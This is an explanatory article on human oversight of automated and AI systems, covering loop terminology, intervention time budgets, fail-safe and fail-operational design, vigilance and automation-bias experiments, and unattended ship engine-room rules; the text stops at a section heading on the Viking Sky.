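# Human oversight of unattended and operator-supervised AI systems

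## What supervised and unattended operation mean

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as an arrangement in which at least one person actively monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. People who ran ships, railways and nuclear plants had to work out how much a machine could do without an attendant, and some of their answers are still more precise than anything written for AI.

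In supervised operation, the system may run only while an operator is watching it and ready to act. An example is a car that steers itself while the driver must keep looking at the road. In unattended operation, the system runs with no operator watching, as a payment server does overnight. An unattended system can still have people who are responsible for it and who will come if it breaks.

Several arrangements fall between constant watching and no human involvement. An on-call operator does other work, or sleeps, until an alarm goes off. A remote operator works from a distance, and is supervising if they watch a screen for the whole shift but on call if they wait for the system to request help. A reviewer looks at logs or samples afterwards, and can only repair what the system has done or change what it does next. One deployment can use several of these people together. *Keeping an Eye on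 AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a wrong finding in one patient's report, a safety officer who reviews the pattern of such errors, and a committee that restricts the tool to certain groups of patients.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on AI classifies these arrangements by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. People who use the phrase often don't specify which of these roles they mean.

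*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no output, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system carries on by default but the person could have stopped or changed the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. Two adjacent levels on the automation scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) show why this difference matters when an operator is inattentive. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the operator has dozed off, the action is therefore blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

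A human out of the loop has no routine part in the decision. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a study of AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) give the example of balancing load on an electricity grid. The corrections take milliseconds and people are too slow to make them, so safety has to come from preset limits and fallback mechanisms. For steady-state running, they recommend a human on the loop. For restoring service after an outage, where a mistake can do major damage, they recommend that the system be unable to proceed without human approval. They add a fourth mode, "human in command", in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and leave individual actions to the machine.

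These labels apply to functions, so a single machine can carry several. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lane (in the loop), picks a new route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to correct it. Even for braking, a person can set the trigger distance beforehand and revise it after seeing how the vehicle behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight and distinguish it from live oversight and delayed review.

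They do not discuss on-call staff, but their distinction between live oversight and later review still applies. They count oversight as live if the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, however many minutes that takes. An on-call operator who arrives in time is therefore giving live oversight with a delay, while one who arrives too late is a reviewer for that fault.

Keeping a human in the loop seems to be the usual arrangement today. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that it is the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human". Such interviews are evidence of what companies intend. Whether reducing human involvement is safe depends on factors other than confidence, above all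 how quickly a fault does harm.

### Oversight and control

Watching a system and judging it correctly will not prevent harm unless somebody can also act. Manheim and Homewood (2025) build on this point in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* by distinguishing control from oversight. Control is an operational measure, applied before or while a system runs, that constrains or stops what the system does. Oversight belongs to management and policy, or comes after the event, and mostly involves detection, repair and incentives. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of oversight, which includes the power to intervene; Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for control and oversight together. The narrower meaning is useful because it shows that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. For example, an alarm that summons an operator is oversight, but it can prevent an accident only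 if the operator has a control to use, such as a valve to close.

Control without a human watching is common and often works well. Manheim and Homewood mention a car's fuel injection pump, which runs within programmed limits and too fast for anyone to follow. This works because engineers can specify in advance nearly everything the pump will encounter. They argue that where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open, nobody can write such limits completely, so people must continue to exercise some judgement. This is a problem for general-purpose AI systems, because the case for human oversight is strongest where the human is least likely to understand what the system is doing.

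Oversight after the fact is less useful when the harm can't be undone. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers the next day, but reviewing an injury can only help prevent another one.

An overseer can also have formal authority over a system but little control over it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers formally oversaw every decision and could override the algorithm. The EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to override it, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

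Following work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Baum and Laux likewise do not count a person who approves everything unread as an overseer, even if every action needs that person's approval. These conditions also matter legally because the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. But an operator could meet all four and still intervene too late, and the EDPS separately asks organisations to give operators enough time to respond.

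### The time available to intervene

The time available to intervene runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to the last moment at which anyone can still prevent the harm. A person is a safeguard against that fault only if

*time to detect + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ time available to intervene.*

Instruments detect a problem when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and an alarm sounds. The operator then has to notice it, which can take much longer than designers assume, partly because of the vigilance decrement, the decline in a person's detection rate the longer they keep watch. Diagnosis means finding out what is wrong and choosing a response. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can cause errors at this step even when the operator has plenty of time.

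In a hypothetical industrial plant, a cooling fault causes harm 20 minutes after its first sign, and starting a standby pump removes the danger at once. One operator is on site. Another is at home, 30 minutes away, and cannot help before arriving.

| Step | Operator on site | Operator at home |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 min | 1 min |
| Notice | 2 min | 2 min |
| Travel | none | 30 min |
| Diagnose | 8 min | 8 min |
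| Act | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total | 14 min | 44 min |

The operator on site starts the pump 6 minutes before the harm would occur, while the operator at home starts it 24 minutes too late. Better training will not help the operator at home, because the journey alone takes longer than the time available. If the company wants to leave the plant unattended, automatic protection has to do the on-site operator's job. Even the on-site operator's 6-minute margin may be too small. If the standby pump needs 7 minutes to bring the temperature down, the operator has to start it within 13 minutes but takes 14.

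Nuclear regulators apply this reasoning formally. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to compare the time available, which comes from engineering models of the fault, with the time required, which comes from task analysis, simulation or observation. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, it expects safety systems to start automatically. When a company analyses the faults its plant must be designed to withstand, it may not ordinarily count on an operator's action until 30 minutes after the control room receives the signal, however quick the operators are. By that standard, the company could not count on even the on-site operator in the example, although the time available exceeds the time required.

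ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes is a design rule, not a measurement of how long people need. The rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they are under stress, surrounded by alarms and not yet sure what is happening. ONR counts the time from when the operator receives the signal, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts it from the initiating event. For actions out in the plant, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes. Where a control room directs such an action, ONR wants the company to add time for communication and travel to the time for diagnosis, which is the step that the operator at home fails on.

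In *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) roughly assumed in 1982 that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful first period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail about once in 10,000. The NRC used these figures to rank the issue of operator actions against other issues, and called the uncertainties very large. It eventually closed the issue without any new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had met the concern. It has been stricter about fires, where its guidance calls for timed demonstrations of manual actions, with operators carrying them out as far as possible.

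So the 30-minute rule is a cautious convention, and not every regulator has adopted it in the same form. ONR accepts exceptions where a company can justify them, and it is revising the principles behind the rule. It expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

### Availability and the cost of stopping

The simplest automatic protection is to stop the machine. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something breaks, and for many machines the safe state is "off". Stopping is a problem, though, if someone has promised to keep the machine running.

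ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026) defines availability as the fraction of time for which a system is capable of doing its job. Commercial contracts usually state it as a percentage and call it uptime. Over a 365-day year, 99.9% uptime allows almost 8.8 hours of downtime, 99.99% allows about 52.6 minutes, and 99.999% allows a little over 5 minutes.

Now suppose the invented plant has automatic protection that shuts it down at the first sign of a fault, and it stays down until the operator called in from home restores it 44 minutes later. Nobody is hurt, but one such call-out uses nearly the whole year's allowance at 99.99%, and a second brings the total to 88 minutes, which exceeds it. An operator on site, who takes 14 minutes each time, could handle three faults a year within the allowance but not a fourth. If the allowance is calculated monthly, it is about 4.3 minutes, and neither operator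 can meet it.

A company in this position can employ people around the clock, promise less, or build a system that keeps working through the fault, which is called fail-operational design. The case for fail-operational design gets stronger as the promised percentage rises, because at some point no person can respond quickly enough. Safety can be another reason to choose it. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers of highly automated vehicles can no longer count on the driver as a fallback, so the vehicle has to handle the fault by itself.

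Their definitions depend on what a system does under a particular combination of faults:

- **Fail-operational:** it stays safe and keeps performing its function at full nominal performance or better.
- **Fail-degraded:** it stays safe and keeps performing its function, but below nominal performance, like a car engine that limps home at reduced speed.
- **Fail-safe:** it gives up its function and moves to a defined condition in which it is safe.
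- **Fail-unsafe:** it cannot maintain a safe state.

Other engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, sometimes for a system that keeps only its core function going until it can stop.

Stolte and colleagues illustrate the scheme with steering that has no mechanical link to the steering wheel. Two electric motors, A and B, move the steering rack. When A develops a fault, a mechanism makes it go slack so that it applies no torque, and A has then failed safe. The car's safety now depends on B. If B alone can supply all the torque that the steering requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Going slack is a safe state for A only because B still works; without a second motor, it would leave a moving car without steering.

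A stop button is a fail-safe mechanism worked by hand, so it too is a sufficient safeguard only where stopping is safe. ONR's guide gives a crane as an example of such a case. The driver may get credit for reacting in well under 30 minutes because the driver is already engaged in the task, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop the crane. In the cooling example, a stop button would make matters worse if it switched off the cooling controller. It would help if it switched off the source of the heat, provided that the heat did stop.

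A stop that looks safe may still depend on somebody nearby. Manheim and Homewood consider a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. The design depends on an observer being present to notice the error. Once the company uses the same car for deliveries, with nobody inside, there may be no one to notice, even though the software is unchanged. Stolte and colleagues make a related point about the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition that an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip. Under one definition in use, this condition reduces the risk of a crash but does not necessarily make the vehicle safe, since other road users still have to get around it.

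Fail-operational systems still need people. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a system that survives its first fault may have no backup left for a second. Someone has to find out that motor A has failed and replace it while motor B is still working. The operator at home, who could not help with a 20-minute fault, can do this if the system reports the first fault instead of silently working around it.

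## Experiments on people who watch reliable automation

Some faults set off no alarm because the system does not recognise them as faults. Supervised operation depends on an operator noticing them, usually while watching a system that works correctly almost all the time. Psychologists have studied this task since the Second World War and have found that people are rather bad at it.

### Mackworth's clock test

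British airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They missed more blips as the watch went on, despite extensive training and good reason to concentrate, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

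Shalev describes the test that Mackworth devised in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a 6-inch pointer go round a plain white surface, moving the same distance every second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

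Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The people who took a break recovered completely. Later experimenters have found this vigilance decrement in many other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Detection is often poor to begin with. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, the detection rate fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%.

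The decrement varies with the task. When Jerison gave people three displays to watch at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people still missed many signals. Detection also gets worse when normal events come faster, even if the proportion of faults stays the same. People who check the output of a fast AI system may therefore miss more faults, although the experimenters used simple sights and sounds, and judging text or code is a different task.

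### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

Researchers use two figures to measure how well a person watches for faults. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that the watcher reports as faults. The hit rate alone is not enough, because someone who reports a fault every second will never miss one.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 3 of the wrong outputs, misses 2, and also stops about 50 of the 995 correct ones. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about one stop in 18 is justified.

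Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, this review is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about 17 times as much harm as stopping a correct output. If each needless stop interrupted a service for one minute, 50 of them would use almost all the downtime that 99.99% uptime allows in a year.

The reviewer could make fewer needless stops by demanding stronger evidence before stopping anything, but would then miss more errors. Signal detection theory separates this choice, called the response criterion, from the reviewer's sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. In its simplest form, sensitivity is

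*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),*

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The same sensitivity is compatible with very different results:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Wrong outputs caught, of 5 | Correct outputs stopped, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 1.7 | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 3.0 | 50 |
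| 10% | 73% | 3.7 | 100 |
| 20% | 85% | 4.3 | 199 |

Researchers have argued since 1963 about what changes during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become less willing to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that people become less able to detect one. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments is an artefact. Participants make hardly any false alarms, so when they become more cautious, only their hits can fall, and the calculation registers a loss of sensitivity that has not occurred. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that this can happen but rejects the claim that sensitivity never declines. A third explanation is that people stop attending for short periods. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies of how detection varies with signal strength consistently find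 that people become more cautious and have lapses of attention, but differ on whether they lose sensitivity.

Experience can reasonably make people more reluctant to report a signal. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that people start out overestimating how common signals are, then reduce their reports towards the true rate. An operator who has watched a very reliable system for months has correctly learned that most suspicions turn out to be wrong, and is therefore less likely to act on one that is right.

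### Complacency when the automation seldom fails

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves, whereas an operator who supervises automation usually backs up the automation and often has other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this situation in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993).

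An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes in detail what appears to be the first of the two experiments. Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in a set of tanks while an automated routine monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions in each 10-minute block. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key. The experimenters had told all the participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

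For half the participants in the constant condition, the routine always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for the other half it always caught 9 (56.25%). In the variable condition, it switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both conditions.

After the fourth block, people in the variable condition caught more than 80% of the failures, while people in the constant condition continued to catch few. The difference was not significant in the first block but was in all 11 that followed. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant group improved, since it now had a great deal to notice, but it never caught up with the variable group.

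Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency, meaning that people stop checking because they assume all is well. They could rule out several other explanations because the two groups had been equally good at monitoring by hand and reacted equally fast. The groups also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group had not neglected its other work. Surprisingly, people whose routine always caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse than people whose routine always caught 56.25%, although the second group had to catch 7 failures in each block instead of 2. With so few people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

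The finding did not hold in the second of the 1993 experiments, where monitoring the gauges was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. This need not contradict Mackworth's results, because the tasks differed. His participants spent up to two hours watching for a skip in a pointer that moved every second, whereas a drifting gauge stayed visible for 10 seconds and the sessions lasted half an hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people detect longer signals more reliably, with the benefit levelling off at about four seconds.

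An automated routine that misses one malfunction in eight is also much less reliable than most systems companies would deploy. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still limit performance when reliability is between 99% and 100%. That seems likely, because an operator would have even less reason to check, but it extrapolates from a machine that failed every few minutes.

### Wrong advice and automation bias

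In the flight simulator, people missed failures they were not looking for. An operator can also examine a case and get it wrong because the system has already suggested an answer. This error is called automation bias, and it is the main risk when a person checks AI outputs one by one.

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) while an AI system suggested a category for each on the standard reporting scale. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

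An experiment like this is more informative than a record of how often people agree with a system. The EDPS also discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool's assessment. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have independently reached the same view. Dratsch and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations because they knew which suggestions were wrong.

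Part of the explanation may be anchoring, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes as a bias that makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst and erodes the skill they need for them. Engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator to watch for rare failures and take over when the automation cannot cope. Mackworth's results suggest that people do the watching badly. Taking over requires practice and an up-to-date picture of what the system has been doing, and the operator gets less of both as the machine does more of the work.

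On this argument, making a system more reliable can make its operator a worse safeguard. An operator whose automation fails every day gets daily practice at taking over, but one whose automation fails once in five years may face that failure with no recent practice. The rare failure is also likely to be difficult, because the engineers have already dealt with the common faults.

It takes time to lose a skill, though. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 young adults did three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, let a computer take over one of them for 10 minutes, and then went back to doing all three themselves. They repeated this four times, and their performance was not measurably worse when they returned to manual control, even compared with a control group of six who never had the automation. They were less good at supervising. When asked which small irregularities they had noticed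 in the automated task, they reported between 25% and 50% of them, depending on the task. So brief automation seems to affect what people notice before it affects what they can do. Bainbridge's claim is about skills that operators leave unused for months or years, so a laboratory session cannot settle it.

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or browser. They cite work in which people who used AI over long periods became less critical, less vigilant and worse at spotting abnormalities. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

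This evidence makes Bainbridge's argument plausible for AI agents, but it is uneven. Some of it is self-reported by users, and some measures things other than oversight, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Evidence that reviewers take shortcuts also does not show how many errors they miss. A company that wants to rely on human review should measure its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates on its own system, using cases whose correct answers it already knows.

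### Do the proposed remedies work?

Rest has the best support. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which Jenkins had people watch a similar clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer pointer signals and reacted more slowly to the light as time passed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Rotating operators should help for the same reason, if the new operator has time to learn what has been happening. But rest does not seem to cure complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues spread their blocks over four separate sessions, and the gap between the two groups kept growing.

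Seeded test errors are deliberate mistakes that a company inserts to see whether reviewers catch them. The evidence that they help is indirect and somewhat contradictory. People detect more signals when signals are common, and those who train with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. But Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), who varied the share of signals between 2% and 36%, found that false alarms rose along with hits. This is like moving down a row or two in the table above. Going from the first row to the second catches 1.3 more errors in every 1,000 outputs but also stops 40 more correct ones.

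In the flight simulator, people who had 7 failures to catch in each block did no better than people who had 2. If that holds elsewhere, a steady supply of seeded errors might not do much for an operator who is busy with other work. A stronger argument for seeding is that it makes feedback possible. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline in their performance over time, and a company can do so promptly only where it already knows the right answer, as it does with seeded errors. The seeded errors would need to resemble real ones, or reviewers will get better at finding errors that don't occur in real work.

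Varying the automation's reliability had a large effect in the simulator, but it is hard to recommend as a remedy. Suppose an automated monitor catches 990 of 1,000 malfunctions and a complacent operator catches 3 of the other 10, so that 7 get through. If the company lowers the monitor's reliability to 90% half the time, the monitor will miss 55 malfunctions on average instead of 10. The operator would then have to catch 48 of the 55, or 87%, for only 7 to get through. Handing the task back to the operator from time to time is a more sensible way to introduce variation, and it keeps the operator in practice. Switching between manual and automated control every 10 minutes did not harm participants, although that experiment did not test whether they became better at catching failures.

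Forced independent judgement means that the reviewer must record an answer before seeing the system's. Research on anchoring gives good reason to expect this to help, because the reviewer cannot start from an answer that is still hidden. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task every time, which removes much of the point of automating it, and there may be no time to do so when a fault develops quickly. The method also doesn't settle what the reviewer should do after disagreeing with the machine. The EDPS suggests two less demanding measures, showing how confident the system is and training radiologists in its strengths and weaknesses. Both are sensible, but experience did not protect the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment from error, so a company should not assume that a training course will protect its reviewers.

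Attention checks are better at measuring alertness than at increasing it. Jenkins found that people detected the most pointer signals, and made the fewest false reports, when they were also responding quickly to the light. A vigilance device that times the operator's responses could therefore detect someone who is drifting off. It would probably not detect complacency, because the people in the constant condition were awake and working the joystick as well as anyone else while they missed the gauges.

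Telling people to concentrate does very little. Mackworth warned some participants that an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. Other participants had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock. After an hour, they received a call encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply. *The vigilance decrement* treats the call as an interruption, which would explain why it worked when other instructions to concentrate did not. But waiting for the telephone made people worse at the task overall, so a check that requires constant readiness can use up some of the attention it is meant to protect.

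### When a person and a machine do better together

One argument for supervised operation is that an imperfect reviewer is still better than none, and the flight simulator results give this some support. In the variable condition, the routine handled about 72 of every 100 malfunctions, and people caught more than 80% of the rest once they had settled in, for a total of roughly 94. The EDPS nevertheless considers it misleading to assume that people and machines work better together. It quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues (2023) that such a system can foster "the worst of both worlds", for example when slow humans hold up a fast algorithm and their bias makes its decisions less consistent.

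In the simulator, catching a missed malfunction could only improve the total, but a reviewer who overrules an AI system can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the system makes 5 errors by itself. If the reviewer corrects the 3 errors they catch but replaces each of the 50 correct outputs they stop with a wrong answer, the final number of errors is 52.

More generally, if all errors are equally bad, overruling reduces their number only when

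*error rate × hit rate > (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate.*

If a reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they reduce the number of errors only when the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. If the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 40 of those errors and introduces 45, which leaves 85. The combination also beats the person working alone if that person would make more than 85 errors without the system. This advantage disappears as the system improves, and may do so sooner than the formula implies if the reviewer becomes complacent and the hit rate falls.

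A second reviewer helps only if they are more accurate than the first. Suppose the second reviewer has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first, makes independent mistakes, and must agree before anyone changes an output. On average, the two reviewers correct 1.8 of the 5 original errors but make about 2.5 correct outputs wrong. That leaves 5.7 errors, still slightly worse than no review. If the second reviewer is always right, perhaps because they are a specialist with more time and information, only 2 errors remain.

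The calculation changes when some errors do more harm than others. If the person can only stop the system, and stopping is safe, 50 needless stops may be acceptable to prevent 3 serious accidents. The same number of stops would be intolerable in a service that has to keep running.

The benefit of a decision aid such as the one the radiologists used depends on how it changes the person's own accuracy. Suppose that correct advice raises accuracy by 4 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, the aid adds 3.6 points on average and takes away 3, for a net gain of 0.6. If it is wrong in 15% of cases, the aid does harm. An aid can therefore improve accuracy overall even if accuracy drops sharply on misleading cases, but a hospital can use that drop to identify which cases need protection.

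A person can also do more good by reviewing fewer outputs. Suppose the system flags 40 of the 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these contain 4 of the 5 errors. Their error rate is 10%, above the threshold, so the same reviewer reduces the total from 5 errors to 4.4 and has far more time for each case. No one reviews the fifth error, because the system did not flag it. This approach works only if the system can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits, and that even a system that detects its uncertainty may not hand the decision over unless its designers have built in a way to do so.

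## Ship engine rooms and metro trains without attendants

Many cargo ships have engineers in the engine room by day and leave it empty at night, with one engineer on call. The on-call engineer can't become complacent about watching the gauges, because that engineer is asleep in a cabin and not watching them. Some metro lines go further and run trains with no staff on board. Both industries have written down, task by task, what has to replace the attendant.

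### Leaving the engine room at night

The rules for ships come from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty that countries negotiate through the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Part E of chapter II-1, which took effect in September 1984, covers "periodically unattended machinery spaces". Under its basic requirement, reproduced in *Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* (2024), the ship must be as safe in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring, as one with people in the engine room. The ship also needs documents showing that its flag state, the country where it is registered, accepts that it is fit to run this way. For passenger ships, the flag state decides case by case whether to allow unattended operation.

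An unattended engine room has no engineer on watch to smell smoke, so it needs good fire detection. In 1971, IMO's *Recommendation on safety measures for periodically unattended machinery spaces of cargo ships* called for a fire alarm that would reach both the bridge and a responsible engineer officer. In port, with nobody on the bridge, the alarm was to sound wherever a responsible officer was on duty. It also called for testing the detection system after installation with simulated smoke or flame under different engine and ventilation conditions, presumably because moving air can carry smoke away from a detector.

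SOLAS also requires early detection of fires in particular places, such as boiler air casings and exhausts. Diesel engines above 2,250 kW, or with cylinders more than 300 mm across, need oil mist detectors, bearing temperature monitors or something equivalent, because an overheated bearing can fill the crankcase with explosive vapour. The wording of the boiler rule is still open to interpretation. In *Fire detection and alarms for boilers in unattended machinery spaces* (2018), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey ships, asked an IMO sub-committee how to interpret it.

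To guard against flooding, the wells that collect liquid at the bottom of the engine room must have level monitoring and be large enough to hold normal drainage for the whole unattended period. If pumps empty the wells automatically, the ship must also have an indicator that shows when water is coming in faster than the pump can remove it, or when the pump is running more often than usual. Otherwise a pump could keep up with a growing leak for days without anyone noticing.

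The flooding rule also requires designers to place the controls for valves that open to the sea where an engineer can reach and operate them before water covers them. Suppose water would cover a valve's handwheel 10 minutes after the alarm, and the engineer needs 7 minutes to wake up and get there, then 4 minutes to close the valve. Moving the control one deck higher might give the engineer enough time, but a louder alarm probably would not.

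Some faults need a response before an engineer could reach the engine room, so standby machinery has to start automatically. If one generator normally supplies the ship and it fails, another must start, connect itself and restart the equipment needed for propulsion and steering. If several generators share the load and one fails, the ship must be able to shed less important loads so that the others do not trip as well. Essential pumps need automatic changeover to a spare. The changeover must also set off an alarm, because the failed pump needs repair and the ship has no spare until then.

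If the remote control system fails, however, the propeller must keep its existing speed and direction of thrust until someone takes control locally, unless this is impracticable. The design is fail-operational because the ship may be in a narrow channel when the fault occurs.

### Waking somebody up

An alarm first sounds in the engine control room, which may be empty at night, so it must also sound in the engineers' public rooms and, through a selector switch, in at least one engineer's cabin. Alarms that need the attention of the officer on watch must also sound on the bridge. The alarm system needs a backup power supply that takes over automatically, and the loss of the normal supply must itself trigger an alarm.

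If nobody responds to an engine room alarm within a limited time, the system sets off the engineers' alarm. IMO's 2009 Code on Alerts and Indicators recommends a limit of no more than 5 minutes. In UK law, *Boilers and Machinery* (2004) requires the engineers' alarm to be clearly audible in the engineers' accommodation. If the engineer on call sleeps through the first alarm, the engineers' alarm goes off 5 minutes later, and a second engineer who needs 6 minutes to wake and climb down arrives 11 minutes after the first alarm. Escalation then protects the ship only if the crew can leave the fault for those 11 minutes and still have time to diagnose and repair it.

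Under New Zealand's version of the rules, in NZ Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (1989), an alarm sounds until someone accepts it, but the visual indication remains until the fault has gone. The light stays on because accepting an alarm shows only that somebody has pressed a button. If an engineer silences the alarm and falls asleep again, the panel will still be lit for the next person.

An engineer who gets up at night to deal with a machinery alarm may be alone in a hot, noisy room full of moving machinery. The Code on Alerts and Indicators recommends a personnel alarm that starts automatically when the engineer on duty responds. The engineer has to reset it at least every 30 minutes, and a warning sounds in the engine room 3 minutes before time runs out. If the engineer still does not reset the personnel alarm, an alarm sounds on the bridge or in the officers' quarters. An engineer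 who collapses just after a reset could therefore lie there for half an hour before anyone knows.

A faster version checks on an officer alone on the bridge. Under IMO's performance standard for bridge watch alarms, a light comes on after a set period of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does not respond, a buzzer sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, an alarm reaches the master or a backup officer after another 15 seconds, and one reaches other crew members 90 seconds after that. At the longest setting, 14 minutes can pass before the last alarm, and a ship doing 15 knots covers 3.5 nautical miles in that time. Near a coast, the crew would need a much shorter setting.

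Both devices are good at detecting collapse or sleep, but neither would detect complacency.

Another question is how alarms for engineers differ from those for bridge officers. At an IMO meeting in January 2026, the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology proposed dedicated performance standards for engine-room alarms, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*. The proposal suggests that at least some engineers consider the existing provisions inadequate, more than 40 years after the SOLAS rules took effect.

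### Viking Sky and the shutdown that protected the engines

SOLAS requires machinery to shut down automatically when it has a serious malfunction that presents an immediate danger. Because stopping the engine can be more dangerous to the ship than letting it run, propulsion machinery may shut itself down only in cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. Any override for this shutdown must be impossible to operate by accident.

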